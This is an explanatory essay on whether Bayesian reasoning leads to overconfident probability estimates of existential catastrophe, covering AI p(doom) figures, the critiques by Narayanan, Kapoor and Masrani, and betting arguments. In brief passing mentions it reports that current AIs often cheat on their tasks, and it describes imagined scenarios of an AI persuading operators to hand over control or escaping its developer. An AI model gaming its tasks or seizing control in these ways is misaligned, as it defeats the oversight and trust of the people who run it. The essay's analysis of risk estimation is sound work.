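# Does Bayesian reasoning lead to overconfident predictions of catastrophe?

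## Probability as degree of belief, and the charge against its use

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the 1990s, philosophers and scientists have published estimates of how likely such an event is, and AI researchers and company executives now do the same for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. Nearly all of these estimates are statements of belief, because there are no past cases to count. The people who make them usually defend the practice by appealing to Bayesian reasoning, a method of holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence arrives. Critics think the method makes guesses look like measurements and, in practice, leads people to predict catastrophe more confidently than is justified. Defenders think that numbers are the best way to state uncertainty, and that bad estimates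 should be checked and corrected.

For years this argument stayed within a few academic and online communities. It spread in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him and added his own probability. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the odds of AI catastrophe had by then become a pressing question for lawmakers and investors.

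### Frequency and belief

The older way to read a probability is as a frequency. A fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on three because threes make up about a sixth of any long run of rolls. The data scientist Steven Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, extends this reading to weather forecasts. Tomorrow happens only once, but a forecaster gives many days a 1 in 6 chance of rain, and if the forecaster is good, it rains on about a sixth of them.

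Researchers can estimate the probability of some catastrophes from something close to a frequency. The Moon's surface, for example, holds a record of large impacts. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used that record to put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

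On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence, which measures how strongly a person believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim considers it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so people can have credences about one-off events. A credence also depends on the person and the information they have, so two people can disagree about the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake, and critics object to this freedom.

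Stern describes Bayesian probabilities as a kind of ranking, in which the order of the risks matters more than the numbers. That is probably too weak for this debate, because Bayes' rule requires multiplying probabilities, which can't be done with ranks. A government deciding how much to spend on a risk also needs to know whether its probability is nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and a ranking doesn't show this, since the top risk could have either probability.

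### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the credence a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence the person holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The same equation holds for the claim that H is false. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

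posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds are the probability that a claim is true relative to the probability that it is false, so a credence of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

Suppose a person starts with odds of 1 to 999 and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The posterior odds are 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%.

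Counting cases makes the result easier to understand. Suppose 100 of 100,000 claims are true, and a test comes out positive for half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. The test comes out positive for 50 true claims and 4,995 false ones, so about 1% of the positives are true. A positive result therefore raises the credence in a claim almost tenfold, from 0.1% to about 1%. A common error is to hear "ten times likelier if the claim is true" and conclude that the claim is now probable.

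A second person who sees the same evidence but starts at odds of 1 to 9 ends at 10 to 9, or about 53%. The two agree on how strong the evidence is, yet the first still gives the claim only one chance in a hundred. More evidence would bring them closer together. After four independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, the first person would be at about 91% and the second at 99.9%. With only one piece, or with pieces whose strength they dispute, their conclusions depend mostly on where they started.

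The dispute is over what people put into Bayes' rule, and whether they do the calculation at all before announcing a result. The arithmetic itself is not in dispute, since the rule is a theorem.

### What the figures in circulation refer to

Definitions of catastrophe vary. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By this definition, a plague that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could, even if nobody died of it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Greaves finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. P(doom), the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe,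 is used even more loosely. Some people use it only for extinction, and many don't specify a time frame.

The figures below come from a few sources. Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates that includes most of Ord's. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's post at some length. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave one number in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) and a lower one in *My AI Opinions*, which was online by June 2026.

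| Who and when | Outcome | Time frame | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | By 2120 | About 1 in 6 | Aird |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" | By 2120 | About 1 in 10 | Aird |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% | Fox LA |
| Alexander, March 2023 | AI causes human extinction | None given | Around 33% | *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* |
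| Alexander, by June 2026 | The first AIs that humans could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | None given | 20% | *My AI Opinions* |

Ord's two figures come from a longer table, which also gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet. He asked readers to treat the estimates as showing only the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be a factor of three too high or too low. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reconsidered four of the risks. He thought that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had "moved that far".

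Ord's 1 in 6 has changed more when other people have repeated it. The title of Stern's article refers to "human extinction", although Ord's figure also covers collapse and permanent dystopia. The Generalist's podcast page *Existential risk and the future of humanity* refers to a "civilization-ending catastrophe" and changes the period from the next hundred years to "this century".

Hubinger's figure of "over 10%" is a lower bound, consistent with a credence of 11% or of 60%. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models low and did not spell out how later systems would kill everyone. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his words correctly but a few lines later misstates his deadline, describing a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". Coxon had written that some AI researchers believe AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade",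 and Shendruk may have conflated the two statements.

Slips of this kind matter because a probability without its time frame is close to meaningless. On the crude assumption that the risk is the same every year, Ord's 10% for AI over a century comes to about 0.1% a year, while Hubinger's floor of 10% over a decade comes to about 1% a year. Hubinger's yearly risk is therefore at least about ten times Ord's, though both get reported as "10%". A 2030 deadline would more than double the yearly rate again. The outcomes also differ, since Hubinger means death for everyone and Ord includes disasters that people would survive.

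The psychologist Pinker (2026), who disputes Alexander's estimates, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three and "has not given dates". Pinker got this range by combining two estimates that Alexander made years apart, and Alexander's latest is the lower one. Neither estimate has a deadline, but the post with the later estimate does give a timetable. In the scenario Alexander finds most likely, humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

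Alexander's 20% also covers only the chance that those first AIs eliminate humanity. If they do not, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential shrinks permanently in some other way, for instance under a regime with abhorrent values or after a nuclear war on the way to advanced AI. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, the total chance of existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, more than twice the p(doom) Alexander reports.

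These estimates make little use of Bayes' rule. Alexander gives arguments on each side (current AIs often cheat on their tasks, but language models seem surprisingly friendly) and then names a number, without saying how much more likely either observation would be in a world headed for catastrophe. Hubinger's post, as reported, has no derivation either. The estimates are Bayesian in that they state a belief as a probability, but few start from a stated prior and multiply it by stated likelihood ratios. An objection to one of these practices may not apply to the other.

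### Four complaints under one name

"Overconfident" is the usual word for what is wrong with such figures, and people use it for at least four different faults.

The most common complaint is that the probability assigned to catastrophe is too high. If the evidence supports 1%, someone who says 10% is wrong by a factor of ten. But that person still considers survival nine times as likely as catastrophe, and so is not claiming to know that catastrophe is coming.

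Overconfidence means holding a credence closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supports, so a very low estimate can be overconfident too. Shendruk lists the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as putting the probability that AI will end humanity at over 95%, or odds of more than 19 to 1. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book, put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at 0.05%, or odds of 1,999 to 1 against. Aird records Fodor adding that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, and Fodor had examined only one route to disaster. But a person who held 0.05% as a settled view would be claiming far more certainty about the future than a person who said 10%. Someone who replaces an estimate that is too high with a tiny one can therefore become overconfident.

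A number can also suggest more precision than its author intended. Aird's database converts every estimate to a percentage so that readers can compare them, and Ord's "1 in 6" appears there as 17% per century and 0.19% per year. Ord never claimed to know the yearly risk to two significant figures. Alexander has the opposite problem, because he rounds away a difference in his own estimates. He suspects his credence is a few points above 20% without an international pause in AI development, and a few points below once he allows for the chance of one. He reports 20% for both because people object to numbers like 18%, and he admits he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low.

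A probability also does not show how firmly someone holds it. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another could have any bias, with every bias equally likely. The right credence that the next toss lands heads is one half for both. If each coin then lands heads once, the credence stays at one half for the fair coin but rises to two thirds for the other. A p(doom) of 10% could resemble either case, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell whether the person who gave it would keep it through a year of news or abandon it after one good conversation.

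The last complaint is that people rely too heavily on a probability when they decide what to do, and someone might make it while accepting the probability itself. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, for example, argues that "even a 1% chance" is enough to call for urgent research and precautionary spending. That 1% is the chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving, which is different from a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who accepts the figure might reasonably ask how much spending it warrants. Lowering p(doom) would not settle that question, because the argument already relies on such a small probability.

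### The critics' case and the reply

Critics rarely set out their argument in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. No data and no theory fix the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.
2. The prior therefore decides the answer.
3. The usual ways of building the estimate push it upward, or make people hold it too firmly.
4. No track record can correct it.
5. People nevertheless use it to justify costly action.

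Shendruk argues for the first premise by comparing p(doom) with other forecasts. A forecast of rain rests on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data. P(doom), she argues, rests on "a hunch with a percent sign", and she quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor making a similar point. Some of the forecasters agree with her about where the numbers come from. According to Aird's database, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called his own 10% made up in 2019 and predicted that he would give different numbers if asked again. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The spread of the estimates also suggests that they rest on little data,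 since disagreements this large do not last long where data are plentiful. Ord's figure for AI is 200 times Fodor's, although part of that gap comes from Fodor's narrower question.

Stern argues for the second premise. Bayesian reasoning is meant to use observed outcomes to turn priors into posteriors, but the relevant outcomes are scarce for human extinction, so in Stern's view Ord's estimates remain subjective priors. Harford argues for the fourth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters are vague and seldom answer for their mistakes, and his remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This remedy is little use for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true. Shendruk and Harford both argue versions of the fifth premise, that talk of extinction draws attention away from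 harms AI is already causing, or from dangers such as nuclear war.

The first two premises imply that the number is arbitrary, which is a serious charge, but an arbitrary number can be too low as easily as too high. The fourth premise adds that nobody will find out which it is. Only the third gives the error a direction, so anyone who claims that Bayesian reasoning leads people to predict catastrophe too confidently, rather than just without basis, has to defend that premise on its own merits. Even if that defense fails, much of the critic's argument could survive, because the fifth premise requires only an unreliable number and an expensive decision.

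Defenders reply that calibrated probabilities are the remedy. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability occur. They argue that refusing to name a number does not remove the underlying belief, because anyone who decides whether to fund safety research is acting on some view of how likely disaster is. If that view is expressed only with a word like "possible", nobody can test it. Others can check a stated probability for inconsistencies, compare it with rival estimates and, where events permit, compare it with what happens. Forecasters who turn out to be too extreme can then learn to be less so.

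The defenders must also explain how anyone could check the accuracy of extinction forecasts. Harford describes a proposal, in which Tetlock is involved, to forecast AI disasters of increasing size, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People would survive the smaller disasters and could check those forecasts, which might provide some evidence about the larger ones.

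## Can an event that has never happened be given a probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest defense of the premise that neither data nor theory determines the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in July 2024. They write that a forecaster trying to persuade a skeptic who doesn't share the forecaster's instincts could count similar past cases (induction), work the probability out from a theory of how the event would come about (deduction), or report a personal judgment. They argue that human extinction by AI has no similar cases to count and no theory to work from. That leaves only personal judgment, which they consider a guess when neither cases nor theory support it.

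### Counting past cases

Most estimates of risk come from counting past events. A car insurer looks at how often similar drivers have crashed, and statisticians call that group of drivers the reference class. The insurer might start with everyone in the same city and then narrow the group by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices of reference class might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

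Political events are harder to place in a reference class. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a Greek exit looked unique. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often those happen. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these classes bears on those questions.

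They concede that the difference is one of degree, since there is never a single correct reference class and the choice always comes down to the analyst's intuition. This weakens their argument somewhat, because a poor reference class might only widen the range of reasonable estimates. Alexander argues along these lines in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He points out that people know most technologies don't destroy the world, which favors a low starting estimate. They also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting technologies would give too low an answer. These considerations make a figure of 99.99% hard to defend, but they do little to settle the dispute between Ord, who estimates 10%, and Fodor, who estimates 0.05%.

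Alexander also claims that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. But ignorance does not supply a neutral number, because the answer depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. Two outcomes (extinction and survival) give 50% each, while three (extinction, permanent collapse and neither) give a third each. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds a related problem with models in which several layers of protection guard against an AI disaster. Because of how the layers relate to each other, someone who is indifferent about them should give a higher probability of doom than one might first think.

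### Working it out from a theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Conan Doyle, in which Sherlock Holmes says before a stakeout that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching his suspect. Holmes can be exact because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. The story treats everything else about the man's behavior as predictable, so Holmes is uncertain only about which bust holds the jewel.

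One example is an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has observed one, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. From these, researchers estimate how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and they extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies for a long period and destroy agriculture worldwide. They use the extrapolated frequency of impacts above that energy as their estimate for a catastrophic impact.

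Suppose, using invented numbers, that impacts with ten times the energy are five times rarer, and that a catastrophic impact has a million times the energy of the impacts on record. Catastrophic impacts would then be 5⁶, or about 16,000, times rarer than recorded ones. If the true ratio were six instead of five, they would be 6⁶, or about 47,000, times rarer, and the estimate would be three times too high. That error is small compared with the 200-fold gap between Ord's and Fodor's estimates. More importantly, a critic of the asteroid estimate can point to the ratio, collect more records and correct it.

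Theory can sometimes support a well-founded estimate for an event that has no precedent. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. They had no past cases to count, so Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the air would carry it away, and found that it could not.

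Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the human brain, then making further assumptions about how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than the ones behind the asteroid estimate. They add that even a correct estimate would not help determine whether people would lose control of the system.

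### Judgment without cases or a theory

A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to draw on can still state a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a judgment is worthless unless it draws on one or the other, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. A good track record might substitute for an explanation, but they argue that success with ordinary events is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

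Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practiced forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The forecasters mostly did not use quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In a more optimistic scenario, an AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

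One of their supporting arguments would also rule out asteroid estimates, which are their own example of sound ones. A careful forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the model behind an estimate is wrong, and that probability can't be calculated from the model itself. They conclude that forecasts which make this allowance are guaranteed to be guesses. But the physicists who estimate asteroid risk might have made a mistake too, so their estimates need the same allowance.

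Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A government that imposes burdens on people owes them a reason, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, which other people can ignore. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to use and modify. The government would have to tell the people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up. If it relied on a p(doom) of 10%, it would owe them a better explanation of that number than that an expert felt it was about right.

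This standard requires more than accuracy. A forecaster's 10% estimate could be correct and still not give a government grounds to impose a rule, though Narayanan and Kapoor accept that private companies may find such forecasts useful. They also acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set this aside because the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates and so bear the burden of proof.

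The standard causes trouble for one of their own conclusions, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That conclusion requires comparing two probabilities, the risk with restrictions and the risk without them. If no method can support p(doom), it is hard to see what supports the comparison. A reader made much the same objection in the comments under the essay.

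Another reader raised a problem with using p(doom) to choose a policy. A government needs to know how much a particular precaution would change the probability, but it is unclear which precautions a given p(doom) already accounts for. An asteroid estimate can leave out human action, because the rock is on its way whatever people do. For climate change, researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable and reliable anyway, so that people will buy them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of published estimates of existential risk, generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates the danger because it leaves out new technology and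 new rules, although economic growth could also make the world more fragile.

### How far Narayanan and Kapoor's objection extends

When AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added a preface clarifying their position. They want people who hear safety advocates quote probabilities, especially policymakers, to understand that no validated model or method produced the figures. They don't expect the advocates to stop quoting them, and they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead anyone. They think it is generally good to make forecasts quantitative. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI, and he considers it extremely valuable.

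In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because people can check those forecasts within a few years. The usefulness of these forecasts still depends on how the milestone is defined. In 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition made the forecast nearly useless for policy.

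In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a follow-up in the same newsletter, they also see nothing wrong with using expected-utility calculations, which weight each outcome by its probability, to decide how much to spend on biological risks. They cite a 2019 report in which a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They reject the same kind of calculation for existential risk from AI.

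Biology may not belong so clearly on the acceptable side. Natural pandemics have a long record, but the risk from engineered ones is harder to estimate. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures then fail to contain it. The results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Even with a model and some relevant data, the researchers' estimates were no closer together than people's guesses about AI.

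### The charge that the number has no meaning

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, makes a more radical objection to estimates like Ord's in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, one of a series of letters to a defender of credences. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's view, since developed by the physicist David Deutsch, that scientists never establish a theory by collecting evidence in its favor. On this view, they propose theories, try to refute them and keep the ones that survive.

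Masrani argues that nobody can predict an event that depends on a future discovery, because anyone who knew today what the discovery would be would already have made it. He thinks nobody can give such an event a probability either. He accepts forecasts that Halley's comet will return and that volcanoes will erupt, because these things will happen whether or not anyone learns more about them. His argument does apply to Malthus's prediction of mass starvation and to predictions about superintelligent AI, since both depend on what people learn.

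Masrani also argues that single events have no objective probability. The next ten years will happen only once, so we can't count how often North and South Korea go to war in them, and he concludes that the probability of such a war is undefined. A forecaster's good record doesn't change this, in his view, because it measures only the forecaster. A few hundred pub quiz questions, none of them about the future, would test a person's calibration just as well.

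He accepts Bayesian statistics, which is his own field of research, but objects to numbers that no data or simulation constrains. In June 2024 he and Ben Chugg answered Alexander's essay point by point in a podcast episode, *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, where they explained that they weren't defending frequentism as a philosophy.

Critics often treat this objection as the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's, but the two have different consequences. A claim is meaningless if nothing could make it right or wrong, and unjustified if it could be right but nobody has good grounds for it. The claim that the galaxy contains an even number of stars, for example, is meaningful but unjustified. Narayanan and Kapoor say that p(doom) is unjustified. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can in principle be given probabilities, and they write that better evidence could in theory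 change their minds about AI.

The distinction matters for the charge of overconfidence, because p(doom) can be higher than the evidence supports only if it means something. A critic therefore has to choose between calling the figure meaningless and calling it unsupported. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks that predictions of AI catastrophe vary so widely because "we are clueless" and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them. But she also thinks that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, are probably closer to an accurate prediction than the forecasters who gave much higher figures. One estimate can be more accurate than another only if both mean something, so her complaint has to be that the estimates lack support.

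Masrani's most persuasive example is also about whether a probability has evidence behind it. In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from the overall expert view that AI agents have about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert, and that after reading the literature he puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler then claims to be more expert than either of them and says the chance is over three orders of magnitude greater than one half. Anyone could defend any number this way, and nobody would learn anything. This is a good reason to ask Ord for his evidence, but it doesn't show that his number is meaningless.

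### Replies to the Popperian argument

The step from "nobody can predict discoveries" to "nobody can give a probability to events that depend on them" is the weakest part of the argument. Predicting the content of a discovery is different from judging whether someone will make one. A mathematician who can't say how a proof will go can still judge sensibly whether anyone will find it within ten years. Political events also depend on future knowledge, since voters and leaders act on what they learn, but Tetlock's best forecasters predicted them better than chance. Beard and colleagues note that the forecasters' success fell off significantly for events more than 12 months away, which is roughly what one would expect if new knowledge made forecasting gradually harder over longer periods. That is a good reason for modesty about the year 2100, but it doesn't favor a low estimate, because we can't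 predict the discoveries that would make AI safer or the ones that would make it more dangerous.

Alexander disputes the claim that single events have no probability. In his example, Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might tell a client that Joe Biden had a 17% chance of being impeached. The team is well calibrated, so an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better over the long run than one who always added five points to them or picked numbers at random. If someone insists that 17% is not "really" the probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

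He and Masrani disagree about less than it seems. Both accept that good forecasters' numbers are informative, but they differ over whether the information is about the event or the forecaster. The trader doesn't need to settle that, but relies on the team because of its record, and no forecaster has such a record for human extinction. Alexander's best argument shows that probabilities for single events can be meaningful and useful, but it does not justify any particular p(doom).

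Alexander also argues that numbers help people speak clearly. A team of engineers might say that humans are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Percentages can express the difference. People who state their estimates can also say in advance which events would raise or lower them, so that others can see where they disagree.

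Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people communicate this well with numbers in practice. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves that. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. If so, a plain verbal warning would work as well, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* for its bluntness, though they disagree with its content. But Khan's remark is only one example, and listeners could see what was odd about it only because she gave a number. If she had called the risk "fairly low", few people would have noticed the disagreement.

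Alexander and Masrani also disagree about whether people need probabilities to make decisions. Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. With no model of alien behavior, the president would still put the military on alert, but not banana plantations. Alexander infers that the president judges an attack more probable than a request for bananas. In Masrani's account, the president thinks of several actions, criticizes each one, asks advisers to do the same, and chooses the action that survives. Masrani reached his own view of AI this way. Although he rejects p(doom), he says in the letters that he cares about the risk and thinks people need to act, because critics refuted his earlier decision to do nothing.

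His method has trouble with deadlines. He says that if more than one option survives criticism, the person should keep going until only one is left, but a president with a day to decide may not get that far. In a talk, the mathematician Häggström (2020) contrasted two attitudes that roughly correspond to Bayesianism and Popper's falsificationism, using examples from the early work on the atomic bomb, covid-19 and AI. He argued that both have important roles in scientific thinking but that only the Bayesian one suits urgent decisions. Falsificationism suits them poorly because it requires testing a theory and waiting for the result, and the decisive test of the theory that a technology will kill everyone is to build that technology. Someone who has to decide before the test needs a way to weigh theories that nobody has refuted yet. Credences are one way, though a rough ranking of the dangers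 might sometimes be enough.

### What betting arguments establish

Defenders of credences also have a formal argument, called the Dutch book argument. In this argument, a credence is the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI disaster will kill a million people by 2050, and a 95% chance that no such disaster will happen. That person should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens, and 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.05 and pay exactly $1 whatever happens, so the person is certain to lose 5 cents. If the two credences added up to less than 100%, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by buying both tickets from that person. Only credences that obey the rules of probability avoid such guaranteed losses, and philosophers call those credences coherent.

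Checking whether someone's probabilities are coherent can expose mistakes even without data about the event itself. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 10,000. The same person thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control for a month, and says that such an escape would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 100. The chance of an escape followed by extinction is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is already five times the total the person gave, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

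But coherence doesn't make a credence accurate. A person who gives extinction 10% and survival 90% is coherent, and so is one who gives 0.05% and 99.95%. In Masrani's exchange of experts, the heckler's figure is incoherent, because three orders of magnitude above one half is 500 and no probability can exceed 1. But coherence is no basis for choosing between Ord's one half and Masrani's 0.00001%.

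The argument also doesn't require anyone to have a single number. A person might buy the disaster ticket at 1 cent or less, sell it at 30 cents or more and refuse to trade at prices in between. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from those prices. If someone thinks the evidence fixes p(doom) only very loosely, giving such a range may be more honest than giving a point estimate.

Masrani rejects betting arguments because they concern perfectly rational agents, whom he regards as imaginary. That objection seems too quick, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic, yet its rules still apply to their calculations. He also quotes Deutsch, who argues that the usual defense of subjective probability is circular. It says people should hold certain beliefs because they would otherwise be likely to lose bets, but "likely" is the very term it needs to explain. This criticism works against the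 claim that particular credences win in the long run, but not against the Dutch book argument, in which the loss is certain. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* argues more narrowly that the theorems cited for Bayesianism generally leave room for correct reasoning that isn't Bayesian.

A ticket that pays out after human extinction is worthless to the buyer, so the price someone would pay for it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Beard and colleagues mention a Metaculus question on human extinction that asks users to answer "in good faith" because it can never reward them for correctly predicting extinction. They also mention a proposal for markets in something that would still be valuable after a catastrophe, such as places in a survival shelter.

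These replies refute the claims that p(doom) is meaningless and that an event needs a precedent before anyone can estimate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the published figures are unjustified does hold up, at least in a limited form. Nobody has produced past cases or a theory that would oblige a reasonable skeptic to accept 10% for AI extinction rather than 0.1%, or 0.1% rather than 10%. Their further claim, that the figures are too unreliable to be useful for policy, doesn't automatically follow, since some policies might make sense across that whole range.

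### How researchers have produced the estimates

Beard and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by examining how people produce such figures. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and informally judged the methods behind them. The table gives their ratings for seven of the methods.

| Method | How it works | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
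| Purely analytical arguments | Reason from humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High |
| Toy models | Extrapolate from smaller events, or multiply the probabilities of several steps | Low | Low | High |
| Bayesian networks | Map how causes affect each other and update the whole map with Bayes' rule | High/medium | High | Low |
| Adapted large-scale models | Apply an existing model, for example of climate or influenza | High | High | Very low |
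| Individual opinion | One person names a figure | Low/medium | Very low | High |
| Opinion surveys | Combine many people's separate answers | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Experts give estimates and reasons, discuss them and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low |

The easiest methods mostly score worst on rigor. The best-known analytical argument, the doomsday argument, rests on the assumption that people alive today probably don't live unusually early in human history. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century.

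About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in this group, and most predictions about AI came from simple surveys. Beard and colleagues found nobody who had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly. Other sciences use expert opinion successfully, and Beard and colleagues don't dismiss it, but they complain that the people who offer it rarely use the available techniques for improving it, such as listing the evidence and stating how much each item changes the estimate.

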